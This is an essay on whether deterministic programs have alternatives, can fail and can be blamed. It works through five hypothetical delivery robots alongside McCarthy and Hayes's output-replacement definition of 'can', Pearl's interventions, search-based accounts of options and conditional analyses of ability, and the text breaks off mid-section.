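# When a deterministic program never takes an action: alternatives, failure to act, and blame

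## A robot that always goes left, and the question it raises

A deterministic program's output is fixed by its code, stored state and input, so it produces the same output whenever these are the same. People still talk about such programs much as they talk about one another. They say that a chess program could have taken the rook, or that a route finder failed to use the bypass. These remarks seem to presuppose an action that the program might have taken but didn't, and it is hard to say what that action could be if the program was only ever going to produce one output.

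Philosophers call the human version of this difficulty the problem of free will. For programs, the difficulty is also practical. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) argued in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* that an intelligent program has to decide what to do by comparing the results of the different actions it can take. It therefore needs an exact sense of "can" that gives it several alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

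### Five robots with one habit

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork each morning. It can deliver 5 parcels down the left corridor or 10 down the right, and it has time for only one corridor. It goes left every time. Five different robots, A to E, would all behave this way.

| Robot | What it works from | Its estimate for "right" | How it picks a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A correct map, which marks the right corridor as too narrow for the robot | 0 parcels | Most parcels |
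| B | A correct map, and a list of moves that omits "right" | None; the move never comes up | Most parcels |
| C | A wrong map, on which the right corridor has no deliveries | 0 parcels | Most parcels |
| D | A correct map | 10 parcels | Least battery wear |
| E | A single line of code, "return left" | None | No comparison at all |

Robots A to D each contain a planner, meaning whatever turns a goal into behaviour. *Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the simplest sort. The programmer supplies a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that each change the state of the world, and the program searches for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The search is very short at a fork. C's program assumes that it has gone left and calculates 5 parcels from the map, then assumes that it has gone right and calculates 0, so it returns "left". D's program gets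 both figures right but ranks the routes by something else. The planner includes mistakes such as B's short list and C's false estimate, because they are part of how those robots turn a goal into movement.

Here, a goal is whatever the planner ranks outcomes by, which is deliveries in A, B and C and a healthy battery in D. E has no goal of its own, though the person who wrote it may have had one. McCarthy (2000) similarly ascribed a little free will to a chess program, because it lists the available moves and scores each one, but none to an automobile. E is like the automobile, since it doesn't compare actions. Programs like E also appear in the theory of choice, usually as problems for a theory. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) use a program that always returns "Low", although "Med" and "High" would yield more,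 as a difficult case for a procedure meant to find the best available action.

A program's source code is the text of its instructions. Its policy is the full mapping from what it may observe to what it does, including observations it never makes. If π stands for a robot's policy and *i* for the input it receives at the fork, then π(*i*) = left for each of the five. Some of them differ on other inputs. C goes right if its map is corrected, while E goes left on any map. If "left" is the only move on B's list, B also goes left on any map and so has the same policy as E, even though their source code is very different.

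### From "it never went right" to "it failed"

Someone who has watched the robot for a month may well conclude that it is failing at its goal. The observation does not get there alone. The inference needs three premises:

1. The could premise: the robot could have gone right.
2. The would premise: going right would have delivered more parcels.
3. The goal premise: delivering more parcels was the robot's goal.

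Moral philosophers make a similar inference. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek quotes the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö's statement of utilitarianism, which says that an action is right if and only if no alternative would have produced greater total welfare. Welfare takes the place of the robot's goal. To apply the rule, one has to know which alternatives there were and what would have resulted from them.

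C satisfies all three premises, at least in the everyday sense of "could". The corridor is open, "right" is on the list of moves, ten parcels are waiting, and the planner ranks routes by parcels. So C fails at its goal. Its planner compares the routes correctly, but its map wrongly shows left as the better one.

The goal premise fails for D. D could have gone right and would have delivered ten parcels, but it ranks its options by how much battery they spare, and it does well at that. The owner, who wanted parcels delivered, can fairly complain about the goal that somebody gave the robot. The premise also fails for E, because E has no goal to fail at.

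The could premise is false for A if "going right" means travelling down the right corridor, which is the natural reading. The premise is true if "going right" means only turning the wheels right, which A's motors can do. But then the would premise is false, because A would get stuck in the entrance and deliver nothing. The inference looks sound for A only if "going right" changes meaning between the two premises.

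B is a harder case. An engineer who looks at the wheels and the corridor will say that B could have gone right. A second engineer, who reads the planner's code, will say that going right was never among B's possible moves. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about what makes an action an option, meaning an action that counts under some stated definition as one the agent could have taken. The set of an agent's options is its menu, and B's menu has two entries for the first engineer and one for the second. Whether B failed at its goal therefore depends on which definition is used, and further observation of B at the fork would not settle it.

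### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can reject the could premise for all five robots. Each robot's code, stored state and input fixed its output, so "right" was impossible. The sceptic adds that nothing fails by not doing what it could not do, and concludes that no deterministic program ever fails at anything. On this view, C, which has an open corridor but a bad map, is in the same position as A, for which the corridor is too narrow.

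Yudkowsky wrote his essay partly because he expected to hear this about machines. He replies that "I could" is short for "I could if I wanted", which determinism does not affect. A commenter on the essay objected that the same reply works for Mars. Someone who doesn't know celestial mechanics might think that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning the mechanics, he can still insist that Mars could be anywhere if it wanted to, but the commenter argued that this only means Mars could be elsewhere if Mars were different, which doesn't help him. The objection is fair, because anyone who holds that C could have gone right needs an account of "could" that does not give a planet the same freedom.

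But the sceptic's position rules out success as well as failure. If each robot has only one option, then a well-made robot that goes right and delivers ten parcels has not picked the better route either, because it had no other. Hájek notes the same oddity in ethics: if only the action that somebody actually performed has consequences, then that action trivially has both the best and the worst consequences.

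McCarthy and Hayes reached the sceptic's sense of "can" differently, by considering narrower and narrower senses of the word until they came to one on which a person can do only what he actually does. They called that sense superfluous. It is consistent, but "can" then adds nothing to "does". They needed it to add something, because they wanted a program to learn from its mistakes by forming sentences such as "had I done thus-and-so I would have been successful" and then altering its own procedures. Such a sentence leads to a better map for C, but it would be false for A, and a program that acted on it would drive into a wall. A person who repairs robots has to make the same distinction, since A needs a wider corridor or a slimmer body, while B needs one more entry in a list.

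So the sceptic is correct that C, given its code, state and input, was never going to go right. But it is doubtful that failing to do something requires an alternative that was possible in that strict sense.

### Another input, or another output

The question "What would the robot have done if things had been different?" can be about the program's input or its output. Only the question about input has an answer that anyone can look up.

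The first thing to vary is the input. The map is a file that the program reads, so one can find out what C would have done with a correct map by swapping the file and running the program. In an input test like this, someone runs the same program on another input *j* and records the result, π(*j*). McCarthy makes the point with chess. A human player studying a chess program may be able to rule out the disastrous moves and still not know which of two others it will make. Someone who has the program and the position can find out by running it on another computer. Neither test requires imagining that a deterministic program breaks its own rules.

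The test shows only how A's program responds to maps. If we give the program a false map with a wide right corridor, it returns "right", but the real corridor is as narrow as before.

The "would" premise concerns what would have followed if the robot's program had returned "right" that morning, with the code and map it actually had. No run of the program shows this, because every run on that input returns "left". The question supposes that π(*i*) is "right" when it is actually "left". Soares and Fallenstein observe that such a question looks ill-defined at first sight for a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment, and that any such procedure faces it whenever it has a decision to make.

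A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. Elementary logic can't separate true counterfactuals from false ones, because in it an "if ... then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and never heated. In this logic, "if the butter was heated to 150°F, it melted" is true, and so is "if the butter was heated to 150°F, it did not melt". Likewise, "if C went right on Monday, it delivered ten parcels" and "if C went right on Monday, it delivered none" are both true. The "would" premise therefore has to mean something stronger than an "if ... then" sentence of this kind.

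Judea Pearl's method, which Salamon explains, gives it a stronger meaning. We draw the situation as a network of causes, force one item to a new value, ignore whatever normally sets that item, and work out the effects. In Salamon's example, we want to know whether a sunny Wednesday would have drawn more visitors to a beach. We keep the day as Wednesday, set the weather to sunny, disregard the season that would usually govern the weather, and compute the number of beach-goers. For the robot, we set the move to "right", disregard the program that would usually govern the move, leave the corridors and parcels unchanged, and find that C delivers ten parcels.

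That answer depends on where we make the change. Salamon lists three candidates: the action itself, the physical innards between the agent's sensors and its movements, and the output of the abstract algorithm the agent is running. If nobody is forecasting the robot's route, it delivers ten parcels whichever one we change. But suppose a dispatcher, a second computer with its own copy of C's code and map, runs that copy each night to forecast the route. If the forecast is "left", it sends a human courier down the right corridor before dawn. If we change only C's action, the robot goes right, finds the ten parcels already delivered, and delivers none. If we change the algorithm's output, the dispatcher's copy also returns "right", no courier goes out, and the robot delivers ten. If we change C's innards, the dispatcher's copy is unaffected, so the robot again delivers none. It would deliver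 ten if the dispatcher made its forecast by scanning the robot instead. So the would premise is true for some of these changes and false for others, even though we start from the same physical facts about Monday each time.

Even the plain version, which changes only the action, depends on the network being drawn in a convenient way. Soares and Fallenstein point out that Pearl's method needs the agent's action to appear as a single item in the network. An accurate description of a machine would instead include a great many transistors, and the method doesn't specify where among them "the action" begins.

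The same problem arises for human choices if the laws of nature are deterministic. As McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if you had chosen differently just now, either something would have violated those laws or the distant past would have been different. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) finds neither consequence acceptable and offers a theory that avoids both. The same dilemma applies to C. If it had gone right on that input, either the processor would have departed from the code or the code would have been different all along. Supposing that C went right with the same code, the same input and a faultless processor requires a logical counterfactual, which is a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had given an output that it does not give.

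McCarthy and Hayes made the simplest stipulation available. They left the program's workings alone, disconnected its output, and supplied another signal in its place.

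## What a program can do: replacing its output and reading its search

McCarthy and Hayes defined this procedure for finite automata, which are very simple machines that run in step with a clock. Each automaton has a state, written as a number, and sends signals to other automata. Its state determines the signals it sends, and its state and the signals it receives fully determine its state at the next tick. In 2000, McCarthy called these machines "as deterministic as you can get" and said he had chosen them for that reason.

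Suppose an automaton *p* sends its signals along *m* lines. Somebody outside the system disconnects those lines from *p* and puts signals on them at every tick, while everything else runs as before. Then *p* can bring about a condition *c* from a situation *s* if some sequence of signals on those lines eventually puts the system into a state where *c* holds, regardless of which signals *p* would have sent itself. McCarthy and Hayes write this as can(*p*, *c*, *s*), with π in place of *c*.

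For the robots, *p* is the onboard computer, and the line runs from it to the motors. If we put "right" on the line, B, C, D and E roll down the right corridor and deliver ten parcels, while A jams in the entrance. So all of them except A can deliver ten parcels that morning, including E, because its one line of code is on the computer's side of the cut.

Output replacement also gives the would premise a meaning. McCarthy and Hayes consider a speaker who claims that a match would have lit if he had struck it the day before. They imagine breaking the connection where the nerves leave his head, supplying the signals for striking a match, and working out what happens next. Whether the match lights then has a definite answer, which depends on such things as whether the match is wet.

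### Three automata

Their worked example has three automata. Write a₁(t), a₂(t) and a₃(t) for the states at time t, and s₁(t), s₂(t) and s₃(t) for the signals that the automata send. All of these are whole numbers from 0 upwards, and they follow six rules:

- a₁(t+1) = a₁(t) + s₂(t)
- a₂(t+1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)
- a₃(t+1) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, otherwise a₃(t) + 1
- s₁(t) = 2 if a₁(t) = 0, otherwise 1
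- s₂(t) = 1
- s₃(t) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, otherwise 1

Automaton 2 adds up whatever it receives and counts the signal from automaton 3 double. Automaton 3 stays at 0 for ever if it starts there. With all three starting at 0, the system runs like this:

| Time | State of automaton 1 | Signal from 1 | Signal from 3 | State of automaton 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
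| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Automaton 2 jumps from 0 to 2 and then climbs by one at each tick. It never goes down, so it is never in state 1.

To find out whether automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, we disconnect s₁ and supply a 1 at time 0. Automaton 2 then moves to state 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so automaton 1 can put it there, although it never will.

If we now reconnect s₁ and disconnect s₃, automaton 1 sends its usual 2 at time 0, so automaton 2 moves to 2 + 2s₃(0). That is 2 if we supply a 0, and more if we supply anything larger. Automaton 2 has then already passed state 1 and can't return, so automaton 3 can't put it there. Automaton 2 can't put itself there either, because its signal goes only to automaton 1, which sends a 2 at time 0 whatever it receives at that moment.

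Automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1 and automaton 3 cannot, although both are deterministic and neither ever does so. This is because the rest of the system would respond differently to their signals. The sceptic was therefore wrong to treat everything a deterministic program never does as equally impossible.

McCarthy and Hayes give two versions of the definition for systems that also receive signals from outside. Suppose the depot manager decides each night which corridor will get the ten parcels and lights a lamp at its entrance. Under the stricter version, which they call can_a, one fixed sequence of outputs has to work whatever comes in from outside. No fixed turn collects ten parcels on every possible morning, so no robot can collect ten in this sense. Under can_b, the outputs may depend on what *p* receives, so *p* can achieve a result if some automaton in its place would achieve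 it. A robot that watched the lamp would collect the ten parcels, so by can_b even E can collect them, although its code never reads the lamp.

### Where to make the cut

Under either version, what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. McCarthy and Hayes concede that this is odd when applied to people, so they treat a person as several automata connected in a row, which we can break at different points.

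| Where we break the connection | What the person can do | What the person cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| At the joints, supplying any movements we like | Jump over a building, or run at top speed for an hour | Fit through a hole that is too small |
| At the nerves that lead to the muscles | Ride a unicycle | Jump over a building, or run at top speed for an hour |
| At the "organ of will" | Dial any particular number | Dial the President's secret number without knowing it |

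Breaking the connection at the joints leaves out the muscles, so the person counts as able to jump over a building. Breaking it at the nerves includes the muscles but leaves out whether the person has ever learned to balance. The organ of will is a hypothetical part that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds the person's knowledge and tries to carry out those decisions. McCarthy later admitted that nobody can define this organ precisely and that it presumably matches no particular part of the brain.

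In a program, the corresponding place can be easy to find. Robots A to D each rank routes by some goal, and we can suppose that this goal is a setting the planner reads. If we change D's setting to "most parcels" and keep its map, list of moves and planner the same, D goes right and delivers ten. B and C already have that setting, and they go left. So with the cut at the goal, D can deliver ten parcels and B and C can't. E has no such setting, so we can't make this cut.

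The definition may not give the verdict that McCarthy and Hayes want, because it requires only that *some* signal works. If the setting also accepts "fewest parcels", then C, whose map shows none on the right, will go right and deliver ten. In the President's telephone example, an organ of will that happened to order the correct digits, one at a time, would also get through. To get that verdict, we have to say which signals the line may carry as well as where we cut it. No goal, however, will send B right while "left" is the only move on its list.

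Even separating the organ of will from the rest of the person doesn't explain remarks like "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". Narrowing the meaning of "can" further to cover such cases would lead to the sceptic's sense, in which a person can do only what he does. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that one should not look for a single best notion of "can", because people use several, sometimes within one sentence.

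In *Free will and determinism*, a letter to Don Perlis about a book of philosophers' essays, McCarthy (1984) stood by output replacement but accepted that the 1969 paper had not made clear enough that different uses of "can" need different systems of automata. Critics apparently missed this point. McCarthy also thought that philosophers dwell on "could have" because they care about praise and blame. A robot mostly needs "can", for the actions still open to it, and needs "could have" only occasionally, to learn from a mistake.

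### Dividing the world into parts

We have to decide what the parts are before we can disconnect one. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a roomful of people. One sees several people, while the other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. The second Martian can work out what the heads can do together, but not what any one person can do, because nothing in his system corresponds to a person.

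The dispatcher raises the same issue. It sends a courier for the parcels when its own copy of C's code returns "left". If we count the two copies as separate parts and replace only C's output, the courier still takes the parcels and C cannot deliver ten. We could also count the two copies as one part with two output lines and put "right" on both. The courier would then stay at home, so this larger part can get the robot to deliver ten parcels.

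McCarthy and Hayes think that one way of dividing a system into parts is usually better than the others. The Martian can point out that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. When the meeting ends, the heads stop affecting one another but keep affecting their bodies. By this standard, the two copies of C's code count as two parts because they never exchange signals.

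They support this with a counting argument. Suppose we have an automaton with *k* states and no outside input, and we write each state in its own cell of a grid with at least *k* cells. Each way of filling in the grid describes the automaton as two smaller ones, with the row as the state of one and the column as the state of the other. To reach the right next state, the row automaton may need a signal about the column, and the column automaton may need one about the row. At worst, each has to send its entire state. We can treat signals that have the same effect on the receiving automaton as one signal, and a good division needs few different signals in each direction.

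Only a few automata with *k* states can be built from two parts that exchange so little. An automaton that divides well in one way is therefore very unlikely to divide well in another, unless the second division is the first with the states renamed. McCarthy and Hayes infer that our ordinary division of the world into people and things almost certainly has "a unique, objective and usually preferred status".

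That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. They sketch the count without carrying it out, and it concerns automata in general, whereas real systems have regularities that most automata lack. For example, a system of two lamps, one that switches on or off every second and one that never changes, has two perfect divisions. We can describe it by the state of each lamp, or by the state of the flashing lamp and whether the two lamps match. Whether they match also changes every second, so in both descriptions neither part needs a signal from the other.

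McCarthy and Hayes mention a creature for whom the separate things in the world are Fourier components, the regular waves that add up to a distribution of matter. In an ideal vibrating string, those waves don't affect one another, although neighbouring pieces of the string do. For delivery robots, the ordinary division into individual robots seems safe, because far more signals pass between a robot's computer and its own wheels than between one robot and another.

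### The same operation in Pearl's notation

Judea Pearl later built a theory of causation around an operation of this kind. In his structural causal models, the values of some variables are given, and each remaining variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. To apply do(X = x), we delete the equation for X, set X to x, and leave the other equations unchanged. Setting Wednesday's weather to sunny, whatever the season, was an example of this.

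The rules for the three automata, written out tick by tick, form a structural causal model. Replacing automaton 1's first signal with 1 is the intervention do(s₁(0) = 1). This deletes the equation that set the signal to 2, and the remaining equations put automaton 2 in state 1 at the next tick.

Forcing the signal to be 1 is different from learning that it was 1. An observer who knew the rules and saw a 1 at time 0 would infer that automaton 1 was not in state 0, because it sends a 2 from state 0. After do(s₁(0) = 1), automaton 1 is still in state 0, but the observer can no longer infer its state from its signal because we have removed the link between them.

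In this notation, can(*p*, *c*, *s*) is true if there are values v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on such that setting *p*'s signals to them, one per tick, makes *c* true at some time. The do-operator gives the effect of one particular setting, and "can" adds that at least one setting has the desired effect. Choosing where to cut now means choosing which variable to put inside the brackets. Whoever draws the model makes this choice, so Pearl's notation doesn't settle whether we should cut at the joints or the nerves.

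### Options as what the search considers

Output replacement does not limit *p* to programs and people. If we treat Mars's pull on the other planets as its output and replace it with a different pull, then Mars "can" disturb Jupiter in many ways that it never will. So output replacement does not answer the objection about Mars.

A different definition avoids this result by looking inside the program. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides the making of a decision into two stages. A mechanism first computes the possible actions and their consequences, and then it picks the action with the preferred consequences and does it. He writes this as two formulas:

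1. Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s)), s)
2. Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if Prefers(actor, Result(a₁, s), Result(a₂, s)), otherwise a₂

Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if the actor does *a* in situation *s*. Formula 1 means that the actor does the action that Choose returns. Formula 2 means that Choose returns a₁ if the actor prefers the result of a₁ to that of a₂, and a₂ otherwise.

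In McCarthy's example, a man called greedy John can do A1, which will leave him with $2 million, or A2, which will leave him with $1 million. He prefers to be richer, so he does A1. Without the formula for Choose, the facts about results don't determine which action John takes, and McCarthy calls a theory made up of such facts nondeterministic. So a deterministic process works by using a theory that leaves several actions open, and one of the facts it uses is the result of A2, which John never does.

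For simplicity, McCarthy leaves out the axioms stating that A1 and A2 are exactly the actions available to John. For a robot, whoever wrote its list of moves has supplied these axioms.

*Possibility and Could-ness* gives a similar account in terms of labels. A simple planner labels every action on its list "reachable", then labels the consequences of those actions, then the consequences of those consequences. If the goal gets the label, the planner returns the actions that led there. Yudkowsky argues that "could" is what such a label feels like from the inside. A commenter objected that "reachable" just means "able to be reached", so the account assumes what it set out to explain. Yudkowsky replied that we can call the label "fizzbin" instead, because the program applies it by rule and never uses the idea of possibility.

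In the same reply he said that computing the consequences takes "surgery on causal graphs", in which the program sets one item to a chosen value and works out the rest. So a search also replaces the program's output, but only in the program's own model of the world. C's planner calculates that going right would yield 0 parcels, but an engineer who puts "right" on the motor line in the actual corridor gets 10.

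Both definitions suit a program that is still computing its output. McCarthy and Hayes argue that because a reasoning program hasn't yet computed what it will do, it is right to treat anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve as something it can do. A forum post, *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, whose author no longer endorsed it when he published it, tries to define "could" entirely by the fact that the program hasn't yet computed its choice. No subroutine can reveal every program's choice in advance, because someone could build a program that consults the subroutine and then does the opposite. But as a commenter pointed out, results of this kind are about all programs at once, and it is often easy to tell what a particular program will do. Anyone can tell what E will do by reading its single line.

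Mars has no list of moves and labels nothing, so it has no options under the search definition. The table shows the result for each robot.

| Robot | Can deliver ten parcels if we replace its motor signals | Can deliver ten if we replace its goal with "most parcels" | Considers going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
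| E | Yes | It has no goal to replace | No |

A's search includes "right" even though the corridor is too narrow, because considering a move doesn't require being able to complete it.

The search definition has its own difficulty with moves that a program skips. Scott Aaronson, commenting on *Possibility and Could-ness*, objected that it makes what a program "could" do depend on the program's efficiency. A clever algorithm examines fewer possibilities than a crude one, but it would be strange if a slow chess program had more options than a fast one just because the fast one skips hopeless moves. Aaronson suggested that Yudkowsky should talk about the space of states that the program can represent, whether or not its search visits them. McCarthy, by contrast, says that people first prune the actions with obviously bad consequences, and that the ones left are those they can do. He notes that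 people say of a pruned action, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't". Here "could" is used in a broad sense that covers every action on the list, while "can't" relies on a narrower sense that covers only the actions left after pruning.

### The same moves from a table

The usual program for tic-tac-toe compares moves. But the game has so few positions that a program could instead look up each move in a table. McCarthy points out that the two programs could behave identically, but only the one that compares moves would have free will in his sense. Ken Thompson had already built chess programs that use tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces. On the search definition, then, whether a program has options depends on its structure as well as its behaviour.

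Suppose the searching program has a faulty scoring rule that scores a winning square too low in one position, so it plays elsewhere. Someone then runs it on every position and copies its moves into a table for a second program to use. Both programs now miss the same win. Under output replacement, either program could have taken the square, because replacing its output with that move wins the game. Under the search definition, only the searching program could have taken it, because it considered the square, while the table program's row for that position contains only the move it makes.

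This difference matters to anyone repairing the programs, because correcting the scoring rule may improve the searching program's play in many positions, while correcting a row of the table improves the table program's play in only one. But the difference seems a poor reason to say that only the searching program missed a win. A defender of the search definition could answer that the table's options were considered earlier, when the searching program supplied its rows. McCarthy describes something similar in people, who practise an action until they respond immediately instead of comparing options. Yet a chess player who plays a memorised opening move compares nothing at the board, and we would still say that she could have played something else.

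It's also hard to say where tables end and searching begins. A table might store a score, instead of a move, for each position. A program could then list the legal moves, look up the score of the position each one leads to, and choose the move with the highest score. That program uses a table, but it also compares the results of its actions, as formula 2 requires.

McCarthy thought that behaviour could still provide evidence of a comparison. In an experiment he proposed, an ape pushes a lever to knock a prize off either side of a shelf, and baffles deflect the prize to the ape or a rival. With one baffle, the ape might learn which way to push for each setting. Six baffles allow 64 arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them got the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it was predicting the bounces.

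### What happens to B and E

By the search definition, B didn't fail, because it had one option and took it, which makes the could premise false. This verdict is wrong because the missing entry is B's defect. If the verdict were right, a programmer could prevent any robot from failing by deleting all but one move from its list, and E, which has no list, could never fail at anything.

Aaronson's suggestion helps less here than one might expect. B's map is correct, so B's program can represent the right corridor and its ten parcels. But the program has no action that leads there, and in Yudkowsky's planner all the labels start from the actions.

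In his 2000 paper, McCarthy gives a better reply by separating having choices from knowing about them. He writes Poss(P, s) for the set of results that an agent P can achieve in situation s. He holds that in the most important case this set depends only on P's causal position, while P's knowledge of the set depends on its internal structure. He says that chess programs have a large set of possibilities and very limited knowledge of it. On this account, "right" was always one of B's options, and B's list of them was incomplete. So B did fail, because of its list, whereas C has a complete list and failed because of its map.

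A defender of the search definition can accept that E could have gone right in the sense of output replacement, and still hold that E has no goal to fail at. If anyone failed, it was the person who wrote "return left".

The separation also fits how we would repair these robots. McCarthy counts a situation s₁ as at least as free as a situation s₂ if the agent can achieve with a single action from s₁ everything it can achieve with a single action from s₂. Widening the corridor would put A in a freer situation. Adding "right" to B's list would leave B's situation as free as before, and B would deliver ten parcels the next morning.

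This reply relies on output replacement to determine which options B had, and output replacement counts a great many things as options. Some sequence of turns of the dial opens any combination safe, so anyone with a working hand "can" open it. A robot with no map "can" deliver to every address in a city by a lucky series of turns. If we judged agents against all of these options, almost all agents would be failing almost all of the time.

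## What a program would do if it tried

The conditional analysis of ability holds that an agent can do something if and only if the agent would do it if it tried. Some versions replace "try" with "choose", "decide" or "intend". On this analysis, a stranger at a locked safe is unable to open it, because she would almost certainly fail if she tried, even though her hand could make the right turns. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, trace the idea back at least to the early twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore. Yudkowsky's "I could if I wanted" is a related idea.

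On this analysis, D could have delivered ten parcels because it would have gone right if it had tried to deliver as many as possible. D's program reads a goal and moves the robot accordingly. Mars has no such alternatives on this analysis, although it does under output replacement, because nothing in Mars would count as trying to leave its orbit or would turn an attempt into a departure.

### A missed putt and a hypnotised walker

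In *Ifs and Cans* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin asked whether he could have holed a short putt that he missed. A golfer who misses a putt has normally tried to hole it, so it was false on that occasion that he would hole it if he tried. Yet a competent golfer who misses from close range is annoyed because he could have holed it. Apparently someone can have an ability at the moment they try to use it and fail.

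C's case is much like Austin's missed putt. C tries to deliver as many parcels as possible and delivers five, and an engineer who finds ten more behind an open door will say it could have done better. But Austin might hole the same putt on a second try, while C will go left every time until somebody corrects its map.

Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, describes Daniel Dennett's account of Austin's putt. Dennett thinks we first have to choose which possible situations to consider. If determinism is true and we consider only situations exactly like the real one just before the stroke, Austin misses in all of them. If we also consider situations that differ in a few minor respects, he may hole the putt in one of them, and then he could have holed it. Dennett thinks the wider set is usually the right one, because otherwise we would have to say that a steamship travelling at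 20 knots cannot do 25. For C, the wider set has to include a situation with a different map, and it isn't obvious whether one false entry on a map is a minor difference.

In Austin's putt, the agent has the ability but the conditional is false. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised the opposite case in the 1960s, in which the conditional is true but the agent is unable to try. *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* (Knowles 2025) gives the example of a person manipulated, by hypnosis or a brain implant, into not wanting to go for a walk. She would go if she wanted to, since her legs work and the door is open, but she isn't free to go because she isn't free to want to.

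This problem is extreme in E's case. To evaluate "if E tried to deliver the most parcels, it would deliver ten", we have to imagine E with something that could try. If we imagine it with D's planner and a suitable goal, the sentence is true, but only because of that planner.

Some philosophers repair the analysis by requiring that the agent has an available action that would typically lead to the result if the agent tried to do it. Harding and Sharadin mention a dancer who becomes nervous and flails whenever she tries to dance. On the repaired analysis, she can still dance if she can try something else, such as following the music, that leads to dancing. The repair also gives the right answer for the hypnotised walker if nothing available to her leads to a walk. However, it already assumes a notion of which actions are available, which is very close to the notion of an option that the analysis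 was supposed to explain.

### Ability and opportunity

An ability is something an agent would reliably succeed in doing if it tried, and an opportunity consists of circumstances outside the agent that allow the action. A person who is strong enough to break a vase keeps that ability when someone wraps the vase in thick bubble wrap, but she has no opportunity to break it until the wrapping comes off. Similarly, "Jian can hit a home run" may be true while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is false, because the first sentence is about a general ability and the second is about one occasion.

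A person can succeed reliably without succeeding every time, so Austin could have both the ability and the opportunity to hole a putt and still miss it. For the robots, the relevant ability is to pick the richer of two open corridors at forks in general.

| Robot | Has the ability to pick the richer corridor | Had the opportunity to deliver ten parcels |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No, because the corridor is too narrow |
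| B | No, because it can only pick the left one | Yes |
| C | Yes, given a correct map | Yes |
| D | Yes, given the goal of delivering parcels | Yes |
| E | No | Yes |

A and C have the same ability, and only C had the opportunity to use it.

B had the opportunity to output "right" but lacks the ability. Output replacement counted "right" as one of B's options, but it tests something different, because it bypasses B's program and the conditional analysis includes it. B's inability doesn't obviously excuse it, since a pupil who can't do long division still fails the arithmetic test.

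The entry for C treats the map as part of the circumstances. If we count the map as part of the robot, C lacks the ability, at least at this fork. Harding and Sharadin face the same choice with language models, programs that continue a piece of text. They suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across the evaluations. By that standard, the map is a circumstance if the depot loads a new one every morning, and part of C if the factory burned it into a chip. Staff at two depots could then disagree about what physically identical robots can do. Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary is largely a matter of convention, but anyone who says C can or can't do something has to state which convention they are using.

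### The consequence argument

The sceptic's best-known argument does not depend on how we define trying. Knowles traces it to a 1975 paper by Peter van Inwagen. Philosophers call it the consequence argument, because it treats our actions as consequences of the laws of nature and the distant past. Applied to D, it runs as follows:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature together imply that D goes left on Monday.
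2. D can't change the state of the world long ago.
3. D can't break the laws of nature.
4. If D can't change certain facts, and those facts imply another fact, then D can't change that other fact either.
5. So, if determinism is true, D can't do anything but go left on Monday.

A supporter of the conditional analysis can reject premise 4. If D tried to change the distant past or the laws, it would fail. But if D tried to deliver the most parcels, it would go right. So in the conditional sense of "can", D can't change the facts that imply it goes left, but it can go right. This reply depends on the conditional analysis, which the case of the hypnotised walker has already given us reason to doubt.

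David Lewis, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), distinguished two claims that premise 3 conflates. One is that I can break a law of nature. The other is that I can do something such that, if I did it, some law would have been broken. Lewis denied the first claim and accepted the second. If he had raised a hand that he in fact kept still, a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred shortly beforehand, but raising the hand would neither have been that violation nor have caused it. Likewise, D doesn't need the power to break a law of nature to have been able to go right. Lewis's reply shows how an ability to do otherwise could be consistent with determinism, but it doesn't establish which abilities D has, since an equally small violation might also precede A's turning its wheels to the right.

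Knowles makes a related point about possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. In some of them, the agent acts differently and the past or the laws are different. The agent would have to *change* the past or the laws only if we hold the actual ones fixed. The consequence argument needs "all-in" possibility, which holds every detail of both fixed.

A compatibilist, who thinks that freedom is consistent with determinism, needs a reason to leave out part of an agent's situation when asking what the agent can do, because the question is about the agent's actual situation. Knowles adds that ignorance is not a good enough reason. If we left out details merely because we didn't know them, people would become less free as we learned more about them. The same point counts against defining "could" by the fact that a program hasn't yet computed its choice.

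### Describing a readable program more coarsely

The philosopher Christian List offers a reason to leave some details out. As Knowles explains his view, what is possible for an agent depends on agent-level facts, which include facts about beliefs, sticks and stones, but not about neurons or atoms. Many arrangements of atoms can make up the same agent-level state, and some of them may lead to different actions. So the agent-level facts might leave two actions open even if the physical facts leave only one.

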